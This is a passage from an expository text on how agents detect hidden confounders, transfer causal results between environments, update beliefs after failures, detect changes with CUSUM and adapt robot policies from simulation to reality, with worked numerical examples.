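This solution works only if the agent can see the context when it acts. If the agent can't see whether a database is live, it can learn from rewards only which action is best on average, as in the randomized trial. Rewards make up for context missing from the old records, but by themselves they don't reveal context missing from the agent's current observations.

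### Finding a confounder by comparing environments

An agent generally can't tell from one set of records whether it omits something important, because a hidden variable could have produced the same pattern as a real effect of the action. Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, show that records from many environments can make hidden confounding testable, even if nobody ran an experiment in any of them.

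Suppose that many companies share their logs. In half the companies, 90% of the databases are test copies, and in the other half, 10% are. Operators at every company delete old rows in 80% of test copies and 20% of live databases, and archive them in the rest. Deletion succeeds only in test copies. Among companies where log entry i is a deletion, that deletion succeeded 90% of the time if another entry, j, is also a deletion, but only 64% of the time if entry j is an archiving.

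A deletion in entry j suggests that the company has many test copies, which makes it more likely that entry i is about a test copy too. This links the operator's action in one database to the result in another, even though the action can't have affected that result.

The link disappears if the operators don't know which databases are live. Suppose that operators at some companies delete 80% of the time and at others 20% of the time, purely out of habit, and that these habits are unrelated to how many test copies a company has. Entry j is then evidence only about the company's habit, and entry i was a success 50% of the time whatever entry j contains.

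In general, let X be the action, Y the outcome and C the recorded context. (Karlsson and Krijthe write T for the action and X for the context.) If there is no latent confounder, then for any two different entries i and j from the same environment,

X_j ⊥ Y_i | X_i, C_i, C_j,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, once we know the action in entry i and the context of both entries, the action in entry j tells us nothing more about the outcome of entry i.

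Karlsson and Krijthe treat each environment as a set of separate mechanisms, which they assume vary independently from one environment to the next. One mechanism determines how people choose actions, another how actions lead to outcomes, and others how common the different contexts and hidden types are. The action in entry j carries information about how people choose, but not about how actions lead to outcomes. It helps predict Y_i only if a hidden variable influences both the choice and the outcome. Karlsson and Krijthe proved this by using a program to check all 40 causal diagrams that their assumptions allow. The action in entry j helped predict Y_i in exactly those diagrams where the hidden variable was a confounder.

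To run the test, we take two entries from every environment and apply any standard test of conditional independence, treating each environment as one data point. We repeat this with new pairs until we run out of entries, then combine the p-values into one using Fisher's method.

Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful when there are few environments. All the pairs from one company reflect the same habits and mix of databases, so a chance correlation between habits and databases across companies will recur across the tests.

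### How well the test works

In simulations, the test detected confounding more often when the confounder was stronger and when there were more environments. More entries per environment also helped, but how much depended heavily on the number of environments. The test is therefore unlikely to help an agent much if its log covers only three companies, even if the log is huge.

Karlsson and Krijthe compared their test with a simpler one, which checks whether the same action has different outcomes in different environments. The simpler test assumes that an action works equally well everywhere. In simulations without confounding, it gave more false alarms the more the outcome mechanism varied between environments. Their own test stayed at its intended false-alarm rate of 5%, with 500 environments and 100 entries from each.

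Another experiment used records of twin births in the United States, with the state of birth as the environment. The features of the families and pregnancies were real, but the treatment and its outcome were simulated so the correct answer was known. The test statistic rose with the bias that the hidden confounders caused. Detection became harder as the number of recorded confounders grew, probably because tests of conditional independence lose power when they adjust for more variables.

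Several violations of the assumptions can make the test report a confounder that doesn't exist. If companies with cautious operators also tend to keep better backups, how people choose actions is no longer independent of how well the actions turn out. Entry j then helps predict the outcome of entry i even without a confounder at the level of the individual database. Selective reporting can also cause a false alarm if companies decide which actions to log based on both the action and its result, and their rules for this differ.

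For this reason, Karlsson and Krijthe suggest reading a positive result as a sign of either confounding or dependent mechanisms, and a negative result as a sign of no confounding. Before trusting a negative result, we should check that how people choose actions in a given context varies between environments. If neither this nor the hidden variable's distribution varies, the test can't detect confounding.

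Even then, a negative result can be wrong. A confounder's effects can cancel out exactly, and the test loses power when they nearly do. The test can also miss a confounder that influences the action very strongly. In the original database example, the operators deleted old rows in every test copy and in no live database. The action in entry i then already shows what kind of database it was, so entry j adds no information. The independence therefore holds, and the test finds no confounding even though the confounding is as strong as it can be.

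### Which results carry over

*Transportability* is the study of when reliable results from one environment also hold in another. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The researcher then marks every variable whose mechanism may differ between the environment the data came from and the new one. The marked diagram is called a *selection diagram*.

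To leave a variable unmarked is to claim that its mechanism, including any unobserved influences on it, is the same in both environments. This is a strong claim, and similar data from the two environments are not enough to support it. The two operators above followed opposite rules, yet their logs have identical frequencies.

Once we have the diagram, we can use a set of rules called the *do-calculus* to work out which quantities we can calculate from which data. For example, one rule lets us identify when observing a variable is equivalent to setting it, and another lets us identify when setting a variable doesn't affect the outcome.

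**A case that transfers.** The paper gives an example with four abstract variables, which we can read as a medical case. A clinic wants to know how many patients would recover (Y) if it gave everyone treatment x. The treatment's effect involves an early test result W and the patient's blood pressure M. The clinic can measure blood pressure but can't set it directly. It has two sources of data:

- Records from a hospital where doctors choose treatments differently. Everything else there works as it does in the clinic.
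- An experiment in a laboratory where blood pressure responds differently. The laboratory sets both the treatment and the blood pressure itself.

Neither place is like the clinic in every respect, but the clinic can take a different piece from each:

P_clinic(y | do(x)) = Σ over w, m of P_hospital(m | x, w) · P_lab(w, y | do(x, m)).

The hospital's records show how blood pressure responds to the treatment and the test result. The doctors' different habits don't matter, because the formula uses only what happened after a given treatment. The laboratory's experiment supplies the rest. Blood pressure responds differently there, but the experimenters overrode that response, so this difference doesn't matter either. The clinic can therefore calculate the recovery rate exactly, without having treated anyone.

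If the diagram stays the same but the hospital's experiment sets only blood pressure and the laboratory's sets only W, the clinic's recovery rate can no longer be determined from the available data. The clinic can still get the first piece from the hospital's records, but neither place can supply the second. The hospital never assigned treatments, and a hidden variable there influences who gets them. The data are therefore consistent with more than one recovery rate.

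The clinic may still be able to narrow the range. Suppose that 60% of patients in a study received the treatment because their doctor chose it, and that 45% of all patients both received it and recovered. If everyone had received it, the result for the first 60% would have been the same. Anywhere from none to all of the other 40% might have recovered, so the overall recovery rate would have been between 45% and 85%. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* applies the same reasoning to the missing piece to get upper and lower bounds for the target environment. An agent can safely discard any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound, and test only the rest.

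The same approach explains why the randomized trial of deleting and archiving was a poor guide to live databases. If the trial recorded the kind of each database, we can put the marker on that variable. Each action's success rate for each kind of database then stays the same in the new environment, and the agent needs to know only the new mix of kinds. If 10% of a new company's databases are test copies, deletion will succeed 10% of the time and archiving 90%.

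If nobody recorded the kind of database, it is one of the unobserved influences on success, so the marker has to go on success itself. No result from the trial then carries over. Based on the diagram alone, the success rate of deletion in the new company could be anything from 0% to 100%, even though the trial measured it accurately at 95%.

These conclusions depend on the diagram, which the researcher must supply. If the researcher leaves out a marker because they don't know that live and test databases differ, the rules will permit a transfer that shouldn't happen. Transportability is therefore most useful for conditions that somebody has already thought of.

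### Whether the data were confounded and whether the environment differs

A latent confounder may have distorted the old data, and the new environment may differ in a way that changes the right action. Either can be true without the other.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* gives an example of confounded data without a hidden condition. Doctors give treatment A to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment B to everyone else. With one choice of numbers, none of the patients on A recover, compared with 37.5% of those on B. But if everyone got the same treatment, 40% would recover on A and 30% on B. The records therefore make the worse treatment look better. No patient of any age does better on B than on A, so an agent that has corrected for the confounding can use the same rule, choosing A, in a clinic with any mix of ages.

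Logs from the companies whose operators deleted out of habit, by contrast, are not confounded, and with enough data the test of Karlsson and Krijthe would correctly find no confounding. A test for confounding isn't designed to find effect modifiers, though, and the kind of database is still one, so these logs could mislead an agent just as the randomized trial did.

A positive result wouldn't be conclusive either. The test gives one result for the whole collection of environments, and works only because they differ from one another. It doesn't identify which of them is unusual, and it uses no data from the environment the agent is about to enter.

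Karlsson and Krijthe also point out that the result applies only to the population the environments came from. If all the data came from hospitals in one country, we may learn nothing from it about hospitals in another country that work quite differently.

An agent needs data from its own environment to find out whether that environment differs from the others. Comparing the new data with the old records will expose some changes, such as an unfamiliar mix of visible contexts. But the new and old data can look the same even when the right action has changed, as they did for the two operators. The agent then has to rely on the results of its actions.

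## Inferring a changed environment from feedback

A single failure may be only noise. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) introduces a text game in which we can calculate exactly how much a failure should change an agent's beliefs.

### The key and the chest

An agent has a locked chest, a key and a hammer. In the normal world, the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In the changed world, the lock is broken, so the key never opens the chest and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the agent can't tell from the message whether the key jammed or the lock is broken.

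Let ν be the probability that the lock is broken before the agent has tried anything. If the lock is broken, k failures in a row are certain. If it isn't, they happen with probability 0.2^k. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a broken lock after k failures is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2^k).

(Here π is a belief, not a policy.) The calculation is easier in odds. With ν = 0.05, the odds of a broken lock start at 1 to 19. Each failure multiplies the odds by 5, because a failure is five times as likely with a broken lock as with a working one. After one, two and three failures, the odds are 5 to 19, 25 to 19 and 125 to 19, or probabilities of 21%, 57% and 87%.

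The result depends heavily on ν. If 30% of locks are broken, one failure raises the probability that this lock is broken to 68%. An agent that thinks only one lock in a thousand is broken puts that probability at 38% even after four failures.

### When to stop trusting the key

Suppose the agent has one attempt left. The key wins if the lock works and the key doesn't jam, which has probability 0.8(1 − π). The hammer wins if the lock is broken, which has probability π. The hammer is therefore the better choice when

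π > 0.8(1 − π), or π > 0.8 / 1.8 ≈ 0.44.

With ν = 0.05, the agent should try the key twice and then pick up the hammer.

This threshold applies only to the last attempt. With two attempts left, trying the key first is never worse, whatever the agent believes, because it can still use the hammer afterwards. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues limited the number of moves so that the agent's choice after a few failures would be its last.

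In the game, either mistake costs only the reward for opening the chest. Suppose instead that hitting a working chest with the hammer does extra damage h, and turning the key in a broken lock does extra damage b, both measured in multiples of that reward. The hammer is then worth π − h(1 − π) on average and the key is worth 0.8(1 − π) − bπ, so the agent should switch when

π > (0.8 + h) / (1.8 + h + b).

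| Extra damage | Switch when π exceeds | Key failures needed if ν = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 2 |
| Hammer on a working chest, h = 3 | 79% | 3 |
| Key in a broken lock, b = 3 | 17% | 1 |
| Key in a broken lock, b = 20 | 4% | 0 |

The bottom row resembles the delete command. If deleting live records is far worse than archiving test records unnecessarily, even a small chance that the database is live is enough reason not to delete.

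Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player that switched to the hammer with probability π(k). When the rules changed 5% of the time, the models gave the alternative tool a 22% probability after one failure and 56% after two, close to the correct beliefs of 21% and 57%. However, choosing tools with these probabilities doesn't win the most games. On the last attempt after two failures, an agent that picks the hammer 57% of the time wins 47% of its games, while one that always picks it wins 57%. Reinforcement learning moved the models towards the better choice if they already tried it often enough.

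Nobody knows the corresponding ν for a model trained on ordinary text. In a first check on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, the final version switched after one failure 95% of the time when it associated the tool only weakly with the obstacle, and 74% when the association was strong. Part of that difference was present before any failure.

### A belief over several types of environment

In a *latent bandit*, the agent chooses repeatedly while a hidden type stays fixed. Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Bandits Revisited*, assume that the agent has already learned from past data how well each action works for each type. It only has to find out which type it is facing. If P_t(u) is its belief in type u, and action x_t in context c_t earns reward y_t, the new belief is

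P_{t+1}(u) ∝ P_t(u) · P(y_t | x_t, c_t, u),

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the calculation from the key and the chest, with any number of types.

In the earlier example, half of the unlabelled servers are test copies and half are live. Hiding old rows works 60% of the time in test copies and 80% of the time in live databases. If it fails once, the probability that the server is a test copy rises from 50% to 67%. If it succeeds instead, the probability falls to 43%.

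Hong and colleagues give two main ways to choose an action:

- **Thompson sampling.** The agent draws one type at random according to its belief, then takes the best action for that type.
- **Upper confidence bounds.** The agent keeps a list of types that are still consistent with its results, and takes the action with the highest reward that any of them predicts. It removes a type from the list when the rewards it earned while acting on that type fall too far below the prediction.

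With m types and n rounds, the regret of either method is at most 3m + 2σ√(6mn log n), where σ measures the noise in the rewards. For Thompson sampling, the bound applies to regret averaged over the possible types. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, so the methods help most when there are many actions and few types.

Both methods are dangerous on an unlabelled server. Deleting old rows always succeeds in a test copy, and no other action has a predicted success rate of 100%, so the upper-confidence method deletes on its first turn. Thompson sampling does so half the time. Both methods would behave the same way even if losing a live database were a thousand times worse, because each picks the best action for a single type and ignores what that action does under the others. That is acceptable for film recommendations, where a few early mistakes hardly affect the long-run average.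 If a mistake is irreversible, the agent should average each action's value over all the types, as in the threshold calculation, which would lead it to archive instead of delete.

A type can also change while the agent is working. For this case, Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits*, add the probability P(u′ | u) that type u turns into type u′ before the next round:

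P_{t+1}(u′) ∝ Σ over u of P_t(u) · P(u′ | u) · P(y_t | x_t, c_t, u).

If administrators turn 1% of test copies into live databases each day, an agent that is certain today that a server is a test copy should be only 99% certain tomorrow. After ten days without new evidence, it should put the probability of a live database at almost 10%. This method keeps what the agent has learned about each type of environment, so the agent can recognise a type that returns, whereas other methods for changing environments discard old data or start again from nothing. The method assumes that the agent's own actions don't cause the changes.

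### Learning the types from past records

Someone must first work out what the types are. *Identifiable Latent Bandits* (Balcıoğlu, Mwai and colleagues, 2024) points out that several models of the hidden types can fit the same records equally well and still recommend different actions. A model is *identifiable* if enough data would rule out all the alternatives, or at least those that recommend different actions.

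One paper studies patients with a chronic disease, whose hidden state is a list of numbers that stays constant while symptoms vary from visit to visit. It trains a neural network to predict which patient a set of symptoms came from, and to do this well, the network has to recover each patient's hidden state. The paper proves that the network recovers this state up to stretching, rotating and shifting, which is enough to choose the right treatment if the treatments' effects are linear in the state.

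The proof also requires that patients differ enough from one another and that two different states never produce the same symptoms once noise is removed. A patient's state is therefore hidden only by noise, and averaging over many visits reveals it. The proof doesn't cover the hardest hidden conditions, where different states look the same to the agent. For example, if a live database and its test copy show the agent the same screen every day, averaging the screens won't reveal which one it is using.

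### When the true type is not on the list

The belief update compares the listed types only with one another, and their probabilities add up to 1 even if every type fits badly. Suppose the chest is rusted shut and neither tool can open it. The agent tries the key twice and then the hammer. The hammer always works in the changed world, so when it fails, the agent becomes certain that the world is normal and uses only the key from then on. If the key failed ten more times, the probability of those failures in the normal world would be about one in ten million, but the agent would remain certain because it has no other explanation.

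A wrong reward table can cause similar trouble. If the table's predictions are off by up to ε, Hong and colleagues' regret bound for the upper-confidence method grows by 2ε for each round, or 2εn over n rounds. In their simulations with large errors, the worst tenth of runs did worse with the table than ordinary bandit algorithms did without it. A version of Thompson sampling that treated the table as uncertain did better than both.

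*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses how Thompson sampling behaves in the long run when it has two models and both are wrong. One example is a seller who misjudges how strongly customers react to price. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the seller thinks sales at price p are either 12 − p or 8 − p. The best price is 6 under the high-demand model and 4 under the low-demand model. The table shows three possibilities for actual demand.

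| True sales | Price | Actual sales | High / low model predicts | Better fit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 − 0.5p | 6 | 4.5 | 6 / 2 | High | 27 |
| 7.5 − 0.5p | 4 | 5.5 | 8 / 4 | Low | 22 |
| 15 − 2p | 6 | 3 | 6 / 2 | Low | 18 |
| 15 − 2p | 4 | 7 | 8 / 4 | High | 28 |
| 17 − 2p | 6 | 5 | 6 / 2 | High | 30 |
| 17 − 2p | 4 | 9 | 8 / 4 | High | 36 |

When true sales are 7.5 − 0.5p, each price produces evidence for the model used to choose it. Dai and colleagues call this *self-confirming*. The seller eventually becomes certain of one model, and which one depends on random variation in early sales. If it is the low-demand model, the seller charges 4 forever and loses 5 in every period.

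When true sales are 15 − 2p, each price produces evidence against the model that recommends it (*self-defeating*), so the seller switches between the two prices forever, although the market never changes. When true sales are 17 − 2p, the high-demand model fits better at both prices (*uniform dominance*), so the seller settles on a price of 6, even though 4 would earn more.

Whether the agent's belief settles or keeps shifting is therefore not good evidence that the list of types is complete. The agent learns more by checking whether the favoured type predicts the results well in absolute terms. The upper-confidence method does something like this when it removes types from its list. If the list becomes empty, the agent has detected that something is wrong, but not what it is.

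### Detecting a change as it happens

An agent may also work in a familiar environment that changes at an unknown time. Statisticians call the problem of noticing this quickly *sequential change detection*, and Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey the methods. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It scores each observation o_t by its log-likelihood ratio,

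ℓ_t = ln [P(o_t | changed) / P(o_t | normal)],

and keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ℓ_t), with S_0 = 0.

S_t stays near zero while ℓ_t is negative on average, and climbs once a change makes ℓ_t positive on average. The agent raises an alarm when S_t reaches a chosen level.

Suppose a service succeeds 98% of the time normally and 70% of the time after a change. Each failure adds ln(0.30 / 0.02) = 2.71 to the running total, and each success adds ln(0.70 / 0.98) = −0.34. With an alarm level of 5, two failures in a row bring the total to 5.42 and trigger the alarm. Two failures with one success between them also trigger it, at 5.08, but with two successes between them the total reaches only 4.74.

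The floor at zero stops a long good record from hiding a new problem. Without it, the total would fall to about −276 after 1,000 normal calls, and after a change it would take about 480 calls just to get back to zero. A long record can also hide a change from a latent-bandit agent that assumes its type never changes.

A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. For this service, the averages are:

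| Alarm level | Quickest trigger | Calls between false alarms | Calls to detect a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 failure | 50 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 2 failures in a row | about 1,100 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 3 failures in a row | about 30,000 | 14.4 |

False alarms become about 600 times rarer from the top row to the bottom, while the delay grows only about fourfold. Xie and colleagues give the general rule. If the agent tolerates a false-alarm rate of α per observation, and α is small, the delay is about

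|ln α| / KL,

where KL is the average of ℓ_t after the change. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how easily observations distinguish two distributions. Here it is 0.58. No method can do much better than this when α is small, and a slight variant of CUSUM has exactly the shortest possible worst-case delay.

These results hold only if the agent knows both success rates and calls fail independently. If brief network faults make several calls fail together, two failures in a row, and therefore false alarms, are much more common than calculated. The agent can also miss a mild change. If the success rate drops to 90% instead of 70%, the total still tends to fall, because it rises on average only when more than 11% of calls fail.

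*A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2017) proposes a detector that works without known rates. It estimates the normal average from its first few observations, then checks for a shift in either direction. *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) also proposes tests for unknown distributions, with delays that grow as slowly as possible, up to a constant factor, as the number of rounds increases. But if an agent enters an environment that has already changed and estimates its baseline there, it will treat the changed success rate as normal and find nothing wrong. The baseline has to come from the environment where the agent learned its behaviour.

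### Changes that the usual action does not show

If a change makes an action that a bandit agent rarely takes much better but doesn't affect its usual action, the usual action's results contain no sign of the change. Liu, Lee and Shroff therefore run a separate CUSUM detector for each action and reserve a small share of turns for actions chosen at random. A larger share shortens the detection delay but wastes more turns.

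In a test on records of clicks on five Yahoo news articles, whose popularity changed over time, the method's regret after T rounds grew roughly as T^0.69. Three other methods adapted by discounting old data or restarting on a schedule, without trying to detect changes. Their regret grew in proportion to T, so they lost about as much per round at the end as at the beginning.

Testing every action equally often is inefficient if only a few reveal the change. In *Learning Where to Look*, Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) use the log-likelihood ratios as rewards for a bandit algorithm, so the agent uses most of its test turns on the action that gives the strongest evidence of a change. They restart the algorithm at regular intervals so that it doesn't settle on whichever action scored highest before the change. When the possible distributions are known, the detection delay approaches the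 theoretical minimum as false alarms become very rare.

### When only a different action can help

If an action produces the same observations in both environments, its log-likelihood ratio is always zero, so the odds never change and the CUSUM total stays at zero.

*On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) contains a lemma that makes this limit precise. Let N_x be the number of times the agent takes action x, and KL_x the divergence between that action's results in the two environments. Then

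Σ over x of E[N_x] · KL_x ≥ d(p, p′),

where p and p′ are the probabilities that the agent answers "live" in a live database and in a test copy, and d(p, p′) = p ln(p/p′) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)). If every action the agent takes has a divergence of zero, the left side is zero, so p must equal p′. The agent gives the answer "live" equally often in both databases.

On the unlabelled servers, archiving succeeds 90% of the time in both types, so its divergence is zero and the agent learns nothing about the type however often it archives. Hiding rows has a divergence of 0.09 in a live database. To answer correctly 95% of the time in both types, d(p, p′) must be 2.65, so an agent in a live database would need to hide rows about 29 times on average. A single deletion would identify the type, but it would destroy the records if the database is live.

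The agent that averages over types always archives, which is safe but leaves its belief at 50% forever. The same problem occurs in pricing. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2023) describes an "uninformative price", at which every possible demand curve predicts the same sales. If that price also looks the most profitable, the seller has to give up some revenue to learn anything. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who knows that one of two demand models is correct and always charges the price that currently looks best. Such a seller can stop learning before finding out which model is correct, according to *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012), while one who follows a modified policy always finds out. Stopping early isn't necessarily a mistake, since a check is worth making only if the answer could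 improve later choices enough to outweigh the loss from making it.

The agent can tell the two types of server apart by deleting records only if it learns whether anyone still needed them. If it sees only the number of rows removed, even deletion has a divergence of zero, and the agent needs another action to distinguish the two types.

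## Moving robot policies from simulation to the real world

A robot gets evidence about its environment much faster than an agent that deletes or archives records. It moves its joints 50 or 100 times a second, and after each movement it can sense how its body responded. However, roboticists usually train walking policies first in a simulator, where falls do no damage.

Consider a four-legged robot with the instruction to walk forward at 0.35 metres per second. Its policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a controller converts this into a torque, or turning force:

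torque = K_p × (target angle − actual angle) − K_d × joint speed.

On the robot in *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), the position gain K_p is 55 newton-metres per radian. A knee that needs 11 newton-metres of torque to hold the body up therefore settles 0.2 radians short of its target, so the policy has to set the target 0.2 radians past the intended angle. This offset rises to 0.3 radians if a payload raises the required torque to 16.5 newton-metres, or to 0.22 radians if there is no payload but the motor delivers only 90% of the torque it should. With a friction coefficient of 0.25, a foot slips if it pushes sideways with a force greater than a quarter of the weight on it. If a command takes effect 40 milliseconds late, a joint turning at 5 radians per second moves another 0.2 radians in that time.

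The robot senses its joint angles, joint speeds, tilt and whether each foot is touching the ground. It has no sensor for payload, motor strength, friction or delay, so these are hidden conditions.

### Training in many simulators at once

*Domain randomization* trains one policy in a simulator whose settings change at random from one attempt to the next. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied 95 settings for a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target. If ξ stands for the settings, p for their distribution and R for the total reward of one attempt, training looks for the policy that maximises

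J(π) = E over ξ ∼ p of E[R | π, ξ].

This is an average over simulators, and the policy with the best average may not be the best in any of them. Suppose a robot has three gaits, half the simulated floors are dry and half are oily, and the reward is the number of metres covered in ten seconds (the numbers are invented).

| Gait | Dry floor | Oily floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stride | 10 | 0 | 5 |
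| Flat-footed slide | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Crouch | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

A robot that must use one gait everywhere learns to crouch. It covers 5.5 metres on average in simulation and 5 or 6 in reality, but on a dry floor it could have covered 10 with a different gait. The sim-to-real gap Γ, which compares a policy's simulated and real performance, would not reveal this shortfall because it is close to zero.

The result also depends on p. If 90% of the simulated floors are dry, the long stride averages 9 metres and the crouch 5.9, so training selects the long stride. The robot then makes no forward progress on oil.

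Training can force a compromise between handling varied conditions and performing the task as intended. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a two-legged robot weighing 19 kg. A policy trained with payloads of up to 20 kg and friction coefficients from 0.05 to 1.5 made the robot walk on its knees in a deep crouch, which the researchers counted as failure because the task required upright walking. With a policy trained on a narrower range, up to 3 kg and friction of at least 0.4, the robot walked upright but fell under loads not covered in training. In a simulated test with 15 kg on the robot's back, this second policy completed 3% of its test segments.

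Widening the randomization range also tended to hurt performance on real robots in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025). Heavily randomized policies had larger errors than ordinary ones in four of five tasks, and the error in a forward jump was 75% larger.

A policy without memory can tolerate a hidden condition but not adapt to it, because it responds to the same sensor readings in the same way on every floor. Outside the range of conditions it was trained on, that response may be unsafe.

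### What memory adds

Suppose the robot with three gaits can remember how its last few steps went. It crouches for two seconds, works out which floor it is on, and then uses the best gait for that floor. It covers 9.2 metres on dry floors and 7.4 on oily ones, an average of 8.3.

In some cases, a controller without memory can't do the job at all. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a tiny example. Let x_t be a deviation that the controller should bring to zero, u_t its correction, and

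x_{t+1} = a·x_t + u_t, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1.

Without a correction, the deviation grows by 10% per step. A memoryless linear controller sets u_t = k·x_t, so each step multiplies the deviation by a + k. To shrink the deviation, k must lie between −2.1 and −0.1 when a = 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 when a = −1.1, so no single k works for both values of a.

But u_t = −0.21·x_{t−1} works for both values of a. Starting from 1, the deviation goes 1.1, 1.00, 0.87, 0.75 if a = 1.1, and −1.1, 1.00, −0.87, 0.75 if a = −1.1. Without control, the deviation is multiplied by a² = 1.21 every two steps whichever sign a has, so the controller can use the value from one step earlier to push in the right direction. It doesn't need to identify the sign of a, so memory can help a policy cope with a hidden condition without detecting it.

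*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result about policies with memory. It compares the learned policy's reward in the real environment with the highest reward any policy could earn there. It assumes that the real environment is one of M simulated ones, and that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average.

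The argument starts with a policy that tries the most informative actions, discards the simulators that don't fit the results, and then acts optimally for the one that is left. Suppose this policy never loses more than C, whichever of the M simulators matches the real environment. Its losses across all M simulators then add up to at most M·C. Domain randomization finds the policy with the highest average reward, so that policy's total loss is also at most M·C, and its loss in the real environment can't be larger than that.

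If no two simulators are nearly identical, C grows only as a power of log H, where H is the number of steps. Without that condition, Chen and colleagues use a different comparison policy and get a loss that grows roughly as √H, so a run 100 times longer has about a tenth of the loss per step. A policy without memory can't guarantee this, because in the worst case it keeps making the same mistake.

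The theorem's assumptions exclude two common situations. In the first, the robot reaches a state it can't leave, such as when it falls and can't get up. Chen and colleagues show that the loss can then grow in proportion to H. In the second, the real floor is unlike every simulated one.

In Peng and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, a policy with memory pushed a puck to its target in 89% of 28 trials. A memoryless policy succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and one trained without randomization failed all 10. When the researchers trained the policy with memory using a fixed simulated time between actions instead of a varying one, its success rate fell from 89% to 29%. The samples are small, but that drop is too large to be chance.

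### Rapid Motor Adaptation

When a policy with memory is trained on average reward, it gets no direct signal about what to remember. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a method from Kumar and colleagues, provides that signal using the simulator's settings, which are available during training.

In the first phase, the simulator supplies 17 numbers that the policy will not have on the real robot: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the ground nearby. A small neural network called the encoder compresses these into eight numbers, z_t, called the *extrinsics*. The policy receives z_t along with the robot's current state and its previous action, and outputs the 12 joint targets. Reinforcement learning trains the policy and the encoder together, so z_t comes to contain whatever helps the robot walk.

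The second phase replaces the information that a real robot won't have. Another network, the adaptation module, receives only the last 50 states and actions, or half a second of movement, and estimates the extrinsics:

ẑ_t = φ(x_{t−50}, …, x_{t−1}; a_{t−50}, …, a_{t−1}).

The correct z_t is still available in simulation, so the module is trained to reduce the squared error ‖ẑ_t − z_t‖². This can work because the difference between the commanded and the actual movement depends on the payload, the motors and the ground. Kumar and colleagues had the robot walk using the module's own estimates, including the bad early ones. If the robot had walked using the correct values, the module would have been trained only on smooth walking and would not have learned how to respond to a stumble.

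On the real robot, the policy runs 100 times a second and the module updates its estimate 10 times a second. Neither network learns anything further.

The 12 kg robot, with plastic on its feet, crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In one run, two of the eight estimated numbers changed when the robot began to slip. They stayed changed after it regained its rhythm, which suggests the module was tracking the slippery floor and not just the stumble. The robot also walked down hiking-trail stairs in 70% of trials, although it had never trained on stairs. It often carried 12 kg successfully, twice the largest payload in training. With the module switched off and more than 8 kg on its back, it rarely fell but didn't move forward either.

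RMA adjusts the robot's behaviour without fully identifying what has changed. Two conditions that call for the same correction can have the same z_t, so the robot doesn't need to distinguish them. In simulation, RMA succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 76.2% for a policy that received the true extrinsics and 56.5% for one that tried to estimate the 17 physical quantities directly. Its success with stairs and heavy loads shows that the method can work outside its training range, but the module always outputs eight numbers, with no indication of when they have become meaningless.

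### Recent results on real robots

Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) returned to estimating physical quantities in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*. Their module uses the last 0.4 seconds of movement to estimate the extra weight on a robot's trunk and the working range of each joint. Engineers can read these estimates as something close to a diagnosis. The researchers changed a 15.7 kg robot before it set off and ran ten trials for each change.

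| Change | Successes without adaptation | Successes with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One leg limited to 10% of its normal range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 2.5 kg payload | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 5 kg payload | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the policy without adaptation was acting on false information: a fixed description of an undamaged, unloaded robot. An accurate estimate also isn't always enough. The robot failed half the time with a 5 kg payload, even though that weight was within the training range.

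Half a second may be too short for larger changes. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trains a single policy on randomly generated robots, with a memory of up to about 18 seconds that continues after a fall. The policy isn't told what kind of body it has and doesn't output an explicit estimate. In a simulated test with twice the randomization, it kept improving over several seconds. On real robots, it switched to walking when the researchers locked a wheeled robot's wheels, and it walked on three legs when they locked a knee, a fault that was not part of training. It sometimes learned from a fall, which is useful only if the robot survives.

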